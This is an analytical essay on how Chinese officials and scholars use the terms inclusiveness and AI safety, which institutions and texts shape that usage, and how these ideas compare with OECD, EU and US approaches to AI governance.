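# Chinese Ideas of AI Inclusiveness and AI Safety, and How They Differ from Western Ones

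## Who shapes Chinese thinking on AI governance, and how should their words be read?

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) at home through binding regulations, industrial plans and technical standards. Abroad, it promotes its own proposals for international rules at the United Nations and in forums it hosts. Nearly all of this material draws on two ideas, which official English versions call inclusiveness and safety (or security). Chinese leaders, diplomats and scholars often use these words in senses that English-speaking readers would not expect. How much weight a statement carries depends on who wrote it and where it appeared.

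Five Chinese words matter most. *Puhui* (普惠) means benefit for all, and official translators render it as "inclusive", "universal" or "for all". *Baorong* (包容) means tolerance or accommodation. Diplomats use it for respect between civilizations, while drafters of domestic rules use it for a lenient approach to new technology. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish the two, using "safety" for harm that a system causes and "security" for attackers and misuse. *Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", which may refer to human control of a machine, political control, or freedom from foreign suppliers. *Shikong* (失控) means loss of control, when an AI system acts outside human control. Chinese officials also often speak of the Global South, meaning developing countries, among which China counts itself.

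"Western" here means the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union and the research community around them. They do not form a bloc. In the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, fifteen Chinese institutions described the United States as stressing innovation and restricting chip exports, the EU as legislating, and Britain as taking a "supportive of innovation" line while seeking influence through its 2023 summit. Western positions also change, so a Chinese remark about "the West" may be out of date a year later. President Biden issued an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

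### The party and the ministries

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government, and under Xi Jinping, its general secretary since 2012, it has taken decisions away from government bodies, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022). After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, mapped the AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Sheehan places the real power in party commissions, which are standing groups of senior leaders. Xi used to chair the one for cyberspace, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Ding Xuexiang, one of the few members of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the one for science and technology. A third handles foreign affairs.

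These leaders seldom write AI rules themselves. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the worldview of Xi and the party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracies that draft the text. Ideas move in both directions between the layers. In 2020, for example, a magazine article showed how delivery apps' algorithms endangered couriers. Within a year, the public outcry led regulators to add provisions on algorithmic scheduling to a regulation that had begun as a way to control online news. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis".

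The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, does most of the drafting. It is also the office of the cyberspace commission, which gives it ready access to Cai. For years it focused mainly on "content security", the political risk in what algorithms spread and models produce. More recently, two bodies under it, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, have taken up other dangers, including loss of human control.

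The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates AI policy across ministries, apparently because the leadership asked it to after ChatGPT appeared. Nobody announced this publicly, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works. The NDRC also leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which probably wrote most of the 2017 national AI plan, now houses the office of Ding's commission and advises the leadership on long-term issues. The State Council, China's cabinet, sits above the ministries and issues the large development plans.

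Foreigners mostly meet officials from the Foreign Ministry. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy within the ministry, and the department's chief holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan warns that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power at home, and that those with power often lack the experience or desire to engage abroad. So a diplomat's account of Chinese AI policy is good evidence of what China wants other states to hear, but weaker evidence of what the CAC will do next.

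### The expert bodies

The policy elite consists of officials and the scholars who advise them, and both groups help form its ideas. Some of the scholars work inside the state. The clearest example is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which the Jamestown Foundation's *China Research Source Sheet* (2017) identifies as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to MIIT and works on standards, testing and certification. The party assigns scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy, to prepare lectures for the Politburo and research for major decisions.

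University centres are a step further from government, though personal ties can bring them closer. Two at Tsinghua University in Beijing are important. The founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy is Fu Ying, whom *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* describes as a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London. By August 2026 the centre had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026). The other, the Institute for AI International Governance, is the base of Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

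Fudan University in Shanghai houses the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), which credits "strong support from the Shanghai municipal government". Its executive director, Chen (2026), writes as a vice president of the university in *AI for good, co-creating the future*. The centre opened at the 2025 World AI Conference, so its work has been tied to Chinese diplomacy from the start.

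Zeng Yi, a scientist known for his work on AI ethics, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His influence rests more on expertise and international contacts than on rank. He associates with scholars who call for attention to extreme risks, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a victory for policy entrepreneurs of this kind. Sheehan is more reserved, finding it unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its member institutions.

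### Ranking the texts

An official comment has more authority the higher its issuer's rank. This basic rule comes from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned it into a guide for journalists. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) explains why the rule works. Party leaders argue in a restricted internal system, *neibu*, and publish the result in the open one, *gongkai*, so documents that many leaders have revised and approved together carry the most weight.

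| Kind of text | Example on AI | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective party documents, speeches by Xi | Xi's address of July 2026 | The direction of policy, and the phrases officials will repeat |
| Party press | Essays in *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal | How the party wants its members to understand the line |
| State Council plans, ministry regulations | The 2023 measures on generative AI | What officials and companies must do |
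| Technical standards and frameworks | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | How regulators sort risks and test for them |
| Signed scholarly essays | Articles in Fudan's journal | One view that the authorities tolerate |

The order follows political rank, not legal force. CAC regulations require companies to register and assess their algorithms, while an essay in *Qiushi* is not legally binding. A testing standard may be a better guide than a speech to what "safe" means in practice.

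Within the party press, editorials in the *People's Daily* carry the most authority, followed by commentator articles. Articles published under pen names are harder to rank. Michael Swaine, a Carnegie scholar, first classed the "Zhong Sheng" columns on foreign affairs as quasi-authoritative and later moved them to the upper end of non-authoritative, while Wang still treats them as authoritative. Two essays from the week of Xi's speech are similarly hard to rank. Wen Ping (2026) published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool") in *Qiushi*, and Huan Yu Ping (2026) wrote in the *People's Daily*. Both bylines probably represent an editorial office, which puts the essays above a professor's writing and below an editorial. Foreign journalists often quote the *Global Times*, but it ranks low because it is a commercial paper.

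Chinese officials write in fixed formulas, *tifa*, which they repeat word for word to show loyalty. Wang's main case is a formula that recurs in AI policy, "coordinating development and security", meaning that the party must pursue growth and *anquan* together. The party line had put development first since 2002. Xi began to argue for equal weight in 2014, but the party's collective documents still put development first in 2015 and adopted the new formula only in 2020. Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. Wang infers that other leaders had quietly resisted. He concedes that nobody could have detected this in 2014, because the other leaders' silence became noticeable only after they began using the formula.

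So even a speech by Xi may be part of an argument he has not yet won. When the formula appears in an AI document, it reflects an agreement about the whole economy, so readers can learn little from it about AI in particular. Counting words cannot replace this kind of reading. In 2012 the Central Party School's newspaper warned cadres against judging an issue's importance by how often a term appeared.

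### What a signed opinion proves

Chinese experts can speak most freely on questions the leadership has not settled. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three senior figures, experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have considerable leeway within those limits. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At the time, China's leaders were alarmed by the American lead and were starting to encourage their technology companies again.

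Logogram thinks it unlikely that such statements are made just to impress foreigners, as some readers suspect, because most of them appeared in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to Chinese audiences. It is more plausible that an expert may want to look far-sighted or may have something to sell. For example, Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China who often warns that AI is hard to control, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

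Public essays are also only part of what scholars write. In 2018 He Yiting, then a vice president of the Central Party School, called internal publication the most important way for the school's experts to advise decision-makers. The sharper version of an argument may never be published openly. Openly published work marks the bounds of acceptable debate, as the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project, and a deleted article shows that its author went too far.

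Experts' influence on policy is harder to prove. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of CASS called for China and the United States to resume official talks on AI, and in May the two presidents agreed to start them. This sequence is equally consistent with Zhao influencing policy and with his knowing which way it was heading. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which collected expert views from the time of Trump's visit, says only that these views help shape the domestic debate and do not reflect official policy.

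The same person can also have two roles. Yao Xu, secretary-general of the Fudan centre, acted as an interpreter of the official line when he explained Xi's speech to viewers in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). Li Yan of CICIR, writing under her own name in the Fudan journal, proposed scientifically defined risk thresholds and "red lines". Her position at CICIR makes it likely that people in the security apparatus discuss such limits, but it does not commit the Ministry of State Security to any of them.

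### The documents in order

Sheehan gives exact dates for the first two regulations below. *Artificial Intelligence*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, has a timeline of other events.

- July 2017: the State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 31 December 2021: the CAC and three other agencies sign the rules on recommendation algorithms.
- 25 November 2022: the CAC and two ministries sign the rules on deep synthesis.
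- July 2023: the CAC and six other departments issue interim measures on generative AI.
- October 2023: Xi proposes the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit.
- July 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts China's resolution on AI capacity building, and the World AI Conference issues the Shanghai Declaration.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework, and China presents an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at the UN.
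- July 2025: China issues the Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- August 2025: the State Council publishes the AI+ plan.
- September 2025: TC260 and CNCERT release version 2.0 of the safety framework, and China announces an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative.
- March 2026: the national legislature approves the 15th Five-Year Plan.
- July 2026: the CAC issues an initiative on governing AI agents, and the NDRC an action plan on AI development cooperation.
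- 16 July 2026: in Shanghai, 29 countries agree to found WAICO.
- 17 July 2026: Xi addresses the World AI Conference.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and forum in Shanghai, also hosted a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in 2026. Xi appeared there in person for the first time that year. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that his fullest earlier remarks on AI came in closed Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke. Cai and Ding attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

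Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four points:

1. Countries should develop AI openly, encourage open source and use the technology to drive growth across all industries.
2. AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and no state should overstretch national security or put its own security above that of others.
3. AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations, and people should use it to increase understanding and tolerance between them.
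4. Governments should agree on a global framework, with an important role for the United Nations, and help the Global South build capacity so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

Civil servants at the Foreign Ministry translate such texts, weighing every word. Mokry (2022) cites research showing that English versions of Chinese government statements can present the government differently from the originals. In Xi's speech, "inclusiveness" under the third point translates *baorong*, while *puhui* becomes "AI for all". Xi later said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but the official English has "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight.

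## What does inclusiveness mean in Chinese AI policy?

In the official English versions of China's AI documents, "inclusive" most often means that all countries, especially developing ones, should share in the benefits of AI. The same word also translates *baorong*, in both its diplomatic and domestic senses.

### The words behind "inclusive"

In November 2025, China gave a United Nations commission on science and technology the Chinese and English texts of four AI documents from 2023 to 2025 (China, 2025). The translators were inconsistent in how they translated *puhui*, even within a single document, and they usually translated *baorong* as "inclusive". They once used "inclusive" for *kaifang*, the everyday word for "open".

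| Chinese phrase | Close translation | Official English | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *puhui jihua* (普惠计划) | plan to benefit all | "Action Plan for Good and for All" | Capacity-building plan, 2024 |
| *puhui baorong* (普惠包容) | benefit for all and tolerance | "shared benefits and inclusiveness" | Capacity-building plan, 2024 |
| *kaiyuan kaifang shequ* (开源开放社区) | open-source, open communities | "open-source and inclusive AI communities" | Capacity-building plan, 2024 |
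| *gongping puhui* (公平普惠) | fairness and benefit for all | "fairness and inclusiveness" | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 |
| *baorong puhui* (包容普惠) | tolerant and beneficial to all | "inclusive and universally-beneficial" | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 |
| *baorong zhili moshi* (包容治理模式) | accommodating model of governance | "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model" | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 |

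Translators usually render *gongping* (fairness) as "fair" or "equitable" and *gongxiang* (sharing) as "shared benefits". But they used "shared benefits" for *gongxiang* in 2023 and for *puhui* in 2024, so an English reader cannot tell which Chinese term it translates.

Near the start of his July 2026 speech, Xi listed questions that AI raises for humanity, the last of which concerned *puhui*. The official English version reads "How to realize AI for all when the divide keeps widening?", while an unofficial translation from the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has Xi asking how to achieve "inclusive benefit". He meant the divide between countries, which he returned to in his fourth point, on the Global South.

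The official English version of Xi's speech uses "inclusiveness" only in the third point, on civilizations. There he asked people to shape AI's values with "humanity's common values" and did not mention cost, poverty or access to technology. A search for the word therefore misses the passage on the AI divide.

Chinese writers also join the two words in a set phrase, where the difference between them matters little. Three days before the speech, Huan Yu Ping called in the *People's Daily* for a governance system that is *puhui baorong*, which Sinocism translates as "universally beneficial and inclusive".

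In domestic regulation, *baorong* means tolerance toward entrepreneurs and engineers. It has little to do with poor countries or civilizations, or with the disadvantaged groups that a European reader might expect "inclusive" regulation to protect. State Council regulations in force since 2020 require officials to give new technologies and business models "inclusive and prudent" (*baorong shenshen*) supervision. Officials must leave a new industry enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety, and may neither ban it out of hand nor leave it unregulated. The CAC and its partner ministries put the same phrase into their 2023 measures on generative AI, which exempt developers who do not offer their models to the public in China.

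### The two founding texts

Chinese scholars take most of the official language they use on global inclusiveness from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), both of which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English. The Initiative has eleven proposals. The Action Plan has six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Its thirteen actions include work on infrastructure, data, open source, energy use, technical standards, safety governance and capacity building.

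The Chinese text of the Initiative contains neither *puhui* nor *baorong*. China first made its substantive demands in the language of equal rights and later described them in terms of inclusiveness.

The tone also softened. In the English Initiative, China "opposes" something four times, including the disruption of supply chains and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. In the Action Plan, China doesn't use the verb and speaks of reducing and removing "technology barriers" without blaming anyone. One reason may be that the Action Plan was published as the document of an international conference, and a list of grievances could have embarrassed the foreign partners.

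Together, the two texts make claims about access to AI, a say in its rules, and respect for each country's culture and political system.

### Access that countries can afford

In the Initiative, China claims that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It asks developers to make the technology available on open-source terms and objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the complaint fits American export controls on advanced chips. This kind of equal right mainly obliges states not to obstruct others. The last of the eleven proposals covers assistance to developing countries, in the softer wording "Efforts should be made".

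The Action Plan is more practical. China proposes to build power supplies, networks and data centres, to help the Global South "in truly accessing and utilizing AI", and to lower the barriers to innovation through shared open-source resources. The plan limits this sharing to "non-sensitive technology resources", a term it does not define. In July 2026 the planning ministry and other departments issued another plan covering eight areas, including data, training and access to computing power, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

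Neither founding text mentions price; that idea comes from the scholars. Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from the Fudan centre, want AI to be "truly accessible, affordable and well-used" in more countries. The Chinese edition uses the phrase *yong de shang, yong de qi, yong de hao* (able to get it, able to afford it, able to use it well). These conditions are separate, since a country may have free access to a model but lack the electricity to run it, or have both but lack engineers who can turn it into a useful service.

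Liang Zheng, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, gives the fullest defence of the official line. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, Liang (2025) describes AI as an "international public good" and development as the ultimate goal of governing it. China Daily (2025) likewise put development at the centre of the Action Plan's six principles. Liang contrasts the Action Plan with the plan the White House had issued three days earlier, which called for strong export controls and for keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation.

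He also reports that "global" appears 20 times in the plan, "international" 16 times, and words for sharing and joint effort 29 times. The Chinese text does contain the word for "global" 20 times, counting the title, but seven of those are in names: the plan's own title, the Global South, and the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The count reflects the drafters' choice of words, not how much China or anyone else will share.

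The English version of the Action Plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", but the Chinese text says AI "can also be" one (*ye keyi shi*), which makes it a possibility that depends on what governments do. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Published model weights come close to this because copying them costs almost nothing, but computing power does not, since a chip in use for one job is unavailable for another.

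Chinese commentators tend to pass over this difference. Huan Yu Ping contrasts "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public product that should circulate. Jiang Tianjiao, a member of Yao's team, argued in *Beijing Review* in July 2026 that AI should be a public resource and not a tool of monopoly for a few countries. This is a coherent view of what governments ought to do, but it describes software much better than chips and power stations, which somebody has to buy.

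### An equal say in the rules

The Initiative's last proposal is to increase "the representation and voice of developing countries" and to ensure "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all. China also supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN and asks for decisions by consensus.

*Inequality in Artificial Intelligence Amidst Great Power Rivalry*, a legal article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, tries to make the slogan of equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules concrete. For equal rights, it proposes balancing control over data against the right to develop with it, and reviewing whether algorithms and computing power are fairly distributed. For equal opportunities, it proposes building infrastructure jointly and sharing the risks of technical aid. For equal rules, it proposes multilateral negotiation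 and legal means of settling conflicts over digital sovereignty.

The Action Plan drops the three equalities and the words "representation" and "voice", and names institutions instead. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The plan also calls for an "inclusive" model of governance that involves companies, think tanks and researchers. Here *baorong* means openness to many kinds of participant, which is closer to the ordinary English meaning of "inclusive" than Xi's point about civilizations is. States still come first, since the action on the UN asks for respect for sovereignty and for "developmental differences".

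Yao and colleagues think equal participation is missing because the EU, the United States, the G7 and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) have led nearly all the main frameworks, while developing countries are "rule-takers". They add that developing countries lack specialist negotiators and cannot afford to follow a dozen overlapping processes at once. In *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University argue that rich countries write rules about the safety of the most advanced models, while poorer ones are more concerned with farm yields, clinics and schools. They wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, an organization that grew out of an annual event held by China's internet regulator.

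Equal say is hard to define. If it means that every state must agree, any state can block a decision, even a rule meant to protect others from that state. In the weapons chapter of the Chinese edition, Yao and colleagues describe the consensus rule as a major obstacle to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, because a few objectors can still stall the talks after more than ten years of negotiation. They do not ask whether the consensus that China wants for AI in general would run into the same difficulty.

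### Respect for each country's culture and political system

China ties inclusiveness to sovereignty. The Initiative says that anyone supplying AI products to other countries should "strictly abide by their laws", and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 has the strongest wording, asking suppliers to respect other countries' "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values". Taken literally, this would require a foreign chatbot company to follow a country's censorship rules as well as its privacy law. The Action Plan lists sovereignty as its second principle, and in its section on data China promises to preserve the diversity of "human civilization".

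This claim is practical as well as political. Developers train most leading models mainly on English text, so the models perform worse in other languages. According to the Chinese edition of Yao's report, only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material for training at scale. Fang and colleagues distinguish two problems. Some groups have too little data for a model to represent them at all. Others appear in the data, but the model represents them with categories and values that do not fit, which matters when a bank or a hospital relies on its output.

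More training text in Swahili or Thai would help with both problems without requiring anyone to accept a government's view of its national culture. Chinese official texts seldom separate improving data from protecting culture. A single sentence of the Action Plan combines diverse data, the removal of bias and the protection of civilizations.

### The "intelligence divide" and its figures

"Intelligence divide" (*zhineng honggou*) is the usual Chinese name for the inequality that inclusiveness should remedy. Fang and colleagues place it third in a sequence, after two forms of the digital divide: unequal access to the internet and unequal skill in using it. The intelligence divide depends on computing power, algorithms, data, talent and rules, which are mostly controlled by outsiders whom a poor country cannot influence.

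Yao and colleagues describe six gaps in AI, in computing, data, algorithms, tokens, applications and the wider ecosystem of power supply, networks and skilled people. The token gap is the least familiar and affects price most directly. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. A common English word is often a single token, but the software may split a Thai or Amharic word into a dozen. A company in Africa or Southeast Asia may therefore pay several times as much to ask a question in its own language as in English. Yao and colleagues give no measurements for this and blame Western services, but the same problem would arise with any Chinese model whose tokenizer favours Chinese and English.

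Their other evidence is mostly second-hand, from international organizations and Stanford University, and it varies in quality:

- **Supercomputers.** North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list in November 2025. This shows how little Africa and Latin America have. It is a poor measure of a gap between North and South, because Asia includes China and India. The list also covers only machines whose owners submit results, and many companies' AI clusters are missing.
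- **Internet use.** In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries were online, against 27% in low-income countries and 35% in the least developed ones. Yao and colleagues add that most of the 2.2 billion people still offline live in rural parts of the least developed countries. That cannot be right, since those countries have only about 1.2 billion inhabitants, a third of them already online.
- **Notable AI models.** American institutions produced 40 in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three.
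- **Electricity.** Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and may need 945 by 2030, while many poorer countries lack a reliable supply.

The World Internet Conference report has similar weaknesses. Its comparison of private AI investment in 2024, $109.1 billion in the United States against $9.3 billion in China, comes from Stanford's AI Index. But its global total of $315.9 billion conflicts with that index, which put all corporate AI investment that year, including mergers, at $252.3 billion. Fang and colleagues also give Africa's share of the world's data centres as "less than 1%" on one page and "around 1%" on another. Huan Yu Ping uses the lower figure and attributes it to an unnamed report on African data centres.

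None of these errors overturns the main finding, since every measure shows Africa and the poorest countries far behind. The figures fit less well with Yao and colleagues' description of China as part of the Global South and a "hub" between South and North. China has far more models than Europe, and the UN research they cite lists China with the United States, Japan and the EU as the places where advanced computing is concentrated. Their description may be reasonable politically, but in computing power and models China is on the richer side of the divide.

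### From technology transfer to capacity co-building

Yao and colleagues want cooperation between richer and poorer countries to move from "technology transfer" to "capacity co-building" (*nengli gongjian*). "Technology transfer" is a softer translation of *jishu shuchu*, literally technology export, in which one side sells or sends a finished product and the other receives it. They argue that a country which only buys equipment, connects to someone else's platform or sends officials on short courses learns little and remains dependent. It supplies raw data and then pays for the services that foreign companies make from it. Once its agencies and companies have built on one supplier's system, changing to another is expensive.

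Co-building would instead give a country the means to run AI itself: local computing infrastructure, trained regulators, models for neglected languages, and tools for testing safety. Fang and colleagues put more emphasis on open source. They describe an "impossible trinity" of technology, capital and politics, meaning that the three reinforce each other, not that one can have only two of them, as in an economist's trilemma. Frontier models are expensive, so investors concentrate in a few companies, and governments then protect those companies with export controls. They argue that cheap open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, interrupt this cycle because local teams can inspect and adapt them without paying for a subscription.

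In the same report, Fang and colleagues give the best objection to relying on published weights, which is that the real bottleneck for most developing countries is often the "organizational capacity to turn models into services". If so, publishing weights requires little of the giver and provides only part of what those countries need.

Chinese practice does not yet match the scholars' standard. Xi's July 2026 offer consisted of 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and multi-country groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The centres might become places for joint work, but the seminars and the warning system look more like the short training and ready-made tools that the Fudan report, from the same month, describes as insufficient. China's 2024 capacity-building plan also relied heavily on workshops.

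The Fudan paper is less demanding when the supplier is Chinese. It presents Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack" AI system. By its own description, a Malaysian company runs the system on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and the national platform adapts models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Malaysia can inspect and modify the models, which is an advantage over renting a closed service. But it still depends on foreign chips, and the paper's warning about the cost of changing supplier also applies to Malaysia.

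### What the concept leaves open

Nobody has said who will pay to help poorer countries with AI. In the Action Plan, China would "encourage leading countries in AI" to help, which creates no duty for the United States or China. Xi's pledges gave numbers of places, centres and countries, but no sum of money. Yao and colleagues outline two ways to finance computing power. Richer and poorer partners could jointly pay for regional data centres, or advanced countries could supply computing power as aid. They do not choose between these, although poor countries would have to pay only under the first. They also note that a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a capacity-building network and a global fund. In the Action Plan, China backed the panel and the dialogue by name but did not mention a fund.

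There is also no measure of how much access is enough. Enough could mean that a ministry can use a foreign model over the internet, that local engineers can run one on their own machines, or that a country can train its own, and the costs of these differ enormously. The closest to a standard is Fang and colleagues' recommendation of a "moderate and sustainable" computing system that suits a country's stage of development, needs and budget. This is sensible advice against prestige projects, but if the budget sets the standard, a poor country with very little computing power could count as having enough, and the gap with rich countries would remain.

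## How does Chinese inclusiveness differ from the Western idea?

Chinese officials who speak of inclusiveness mainly want every country to be able to develop AI and help write its rules. The OECD and European governments mainly want AI systems to treat people fairly, especially members of disadvantaged groups, and to give them a way to object.

Suppose a bank in Lagos uses an American model to assess loan applications, and the model rejects a woman it would have accepted if she were a man. A European lawyer would ask whether the model discriminates and how she can contest the decision. A Chinese diplomat would be more likely to ask why Nigeria depends on an American model and whether the country had any say in the rules, which the woman could also reasonably want to know.

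| Question | Chinese official position | OECD and European position |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be included? | States, above all developing ones | Individuals, especially women, minorities, disabled people and others at a disadvantage |
| In what? | Developing AI, sharing its benefits, writing international rules | Fair treatment, public debate, a way to contest decisions |
| What excludes them? | Export controls, monopolies, closed groups of states | Biased data and models, discrimination, unlawful surveillance |
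| Who must act? | Governments, chiefly through the UN | Governments, companies, courts, regulators and citizens' groups |

The Western answers come from three texts that differ greatly in legal force. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers amended in 2024, is not binding. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is law in all 27 EU member states. The third text is a treaty on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024), a 46-member organization separate from the EU, opened for signature. It had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council of Europe member states. In June 2026, the only ratification listed in the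 Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* was that of the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state.

### Countries or people

Under the heading "inclusive growth", the OECD asks everyone involved with AI to work for the "inclusion of underrepresented populations" and to reduce economic, social and gender inequalities. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act similarly describes diversity and fairness as involving diverse people, promoting equal access and gender equality, and avoiding unlawful bias. Governments that join the Council of Europe convention promise to take measures against inequality and to consider the needs of children and disabled people.

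Chinese diplomats talk about equality among countries. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked the UN for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" for all countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025).

Both sides value "cultural diversity", but the EU recital uses the term for the people whom developers should involve and serve, while Xi said in July 2026 that he wanted AI to respect "the cultural uniqueness of other nations".

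The contrast appeared in domestic Chinese ethics before it reached diplomacy. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the principles of the science ministry's expert committee with those of an EU expert group. On fairness, the Europeans named groups defined by gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee wanted to upgrade all industries, narrow the gaps between regions and prevent data monopolies. Fung and Etienne trace the difference to a Confucian concern for the community and an Enlightenment concern for the individual. Culture can't explain the whole difference, because two lists of principles are weak evidence for such a broad claim and Chinese regulators have since written protections for specific groups into binding rules.

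### What excludes them, and who must act

For Chinese officials, exclusion is mostly something that powerful countries and companies do to weaker ones. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) connects this view with China's own experience. In 2015 the United States barred Intel and other companies from selling advanced chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories, and the Dutch government later restricted exports of chip-making machines. Since about 2019 China has campaigned for equal benefits from AI and against "exclusive blocs". Many Chinese scholars found few willing partners in the West and advised the government to turn to the Global South. The campaign thus began partly as a way to protect China's own supply of technology. Poorer countries have reasons to support it, but for many of them a lack of money and electricity is a bigger problem than a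 lack of export licences.

European governments also worry about exclusion by the state. In the preamble to their convention, the members of the Council of Europe oppose using AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. China's Global AI Governance Initiative contains no comparable warning about how a government treats its own citizens.

The convention gives people some means of acting against the authorities. Where AI violates human rights, they must be able to complain and receive enough information to contest a decision. Independent bodies must oversee compliance, and governments should open important questions to public discussion. China's 2025 Action Plan, by contrast, gives the main role to governments at the UN.

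European governments have also kept exceptions for themselves. Parties to the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. Each government can also decide how to deal with private companies. The EU will apply the AI Act to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, rejected job applicants will have to rely mostly on older discrimination and privacy laws. The Council of the EU said the changes would help with compliance without reducing protection.

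### The American change of course

The United States has moved away from this idea of inclusion since January 2025. That month, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that had a section on "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", which told agencies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. Three days later, he issued an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

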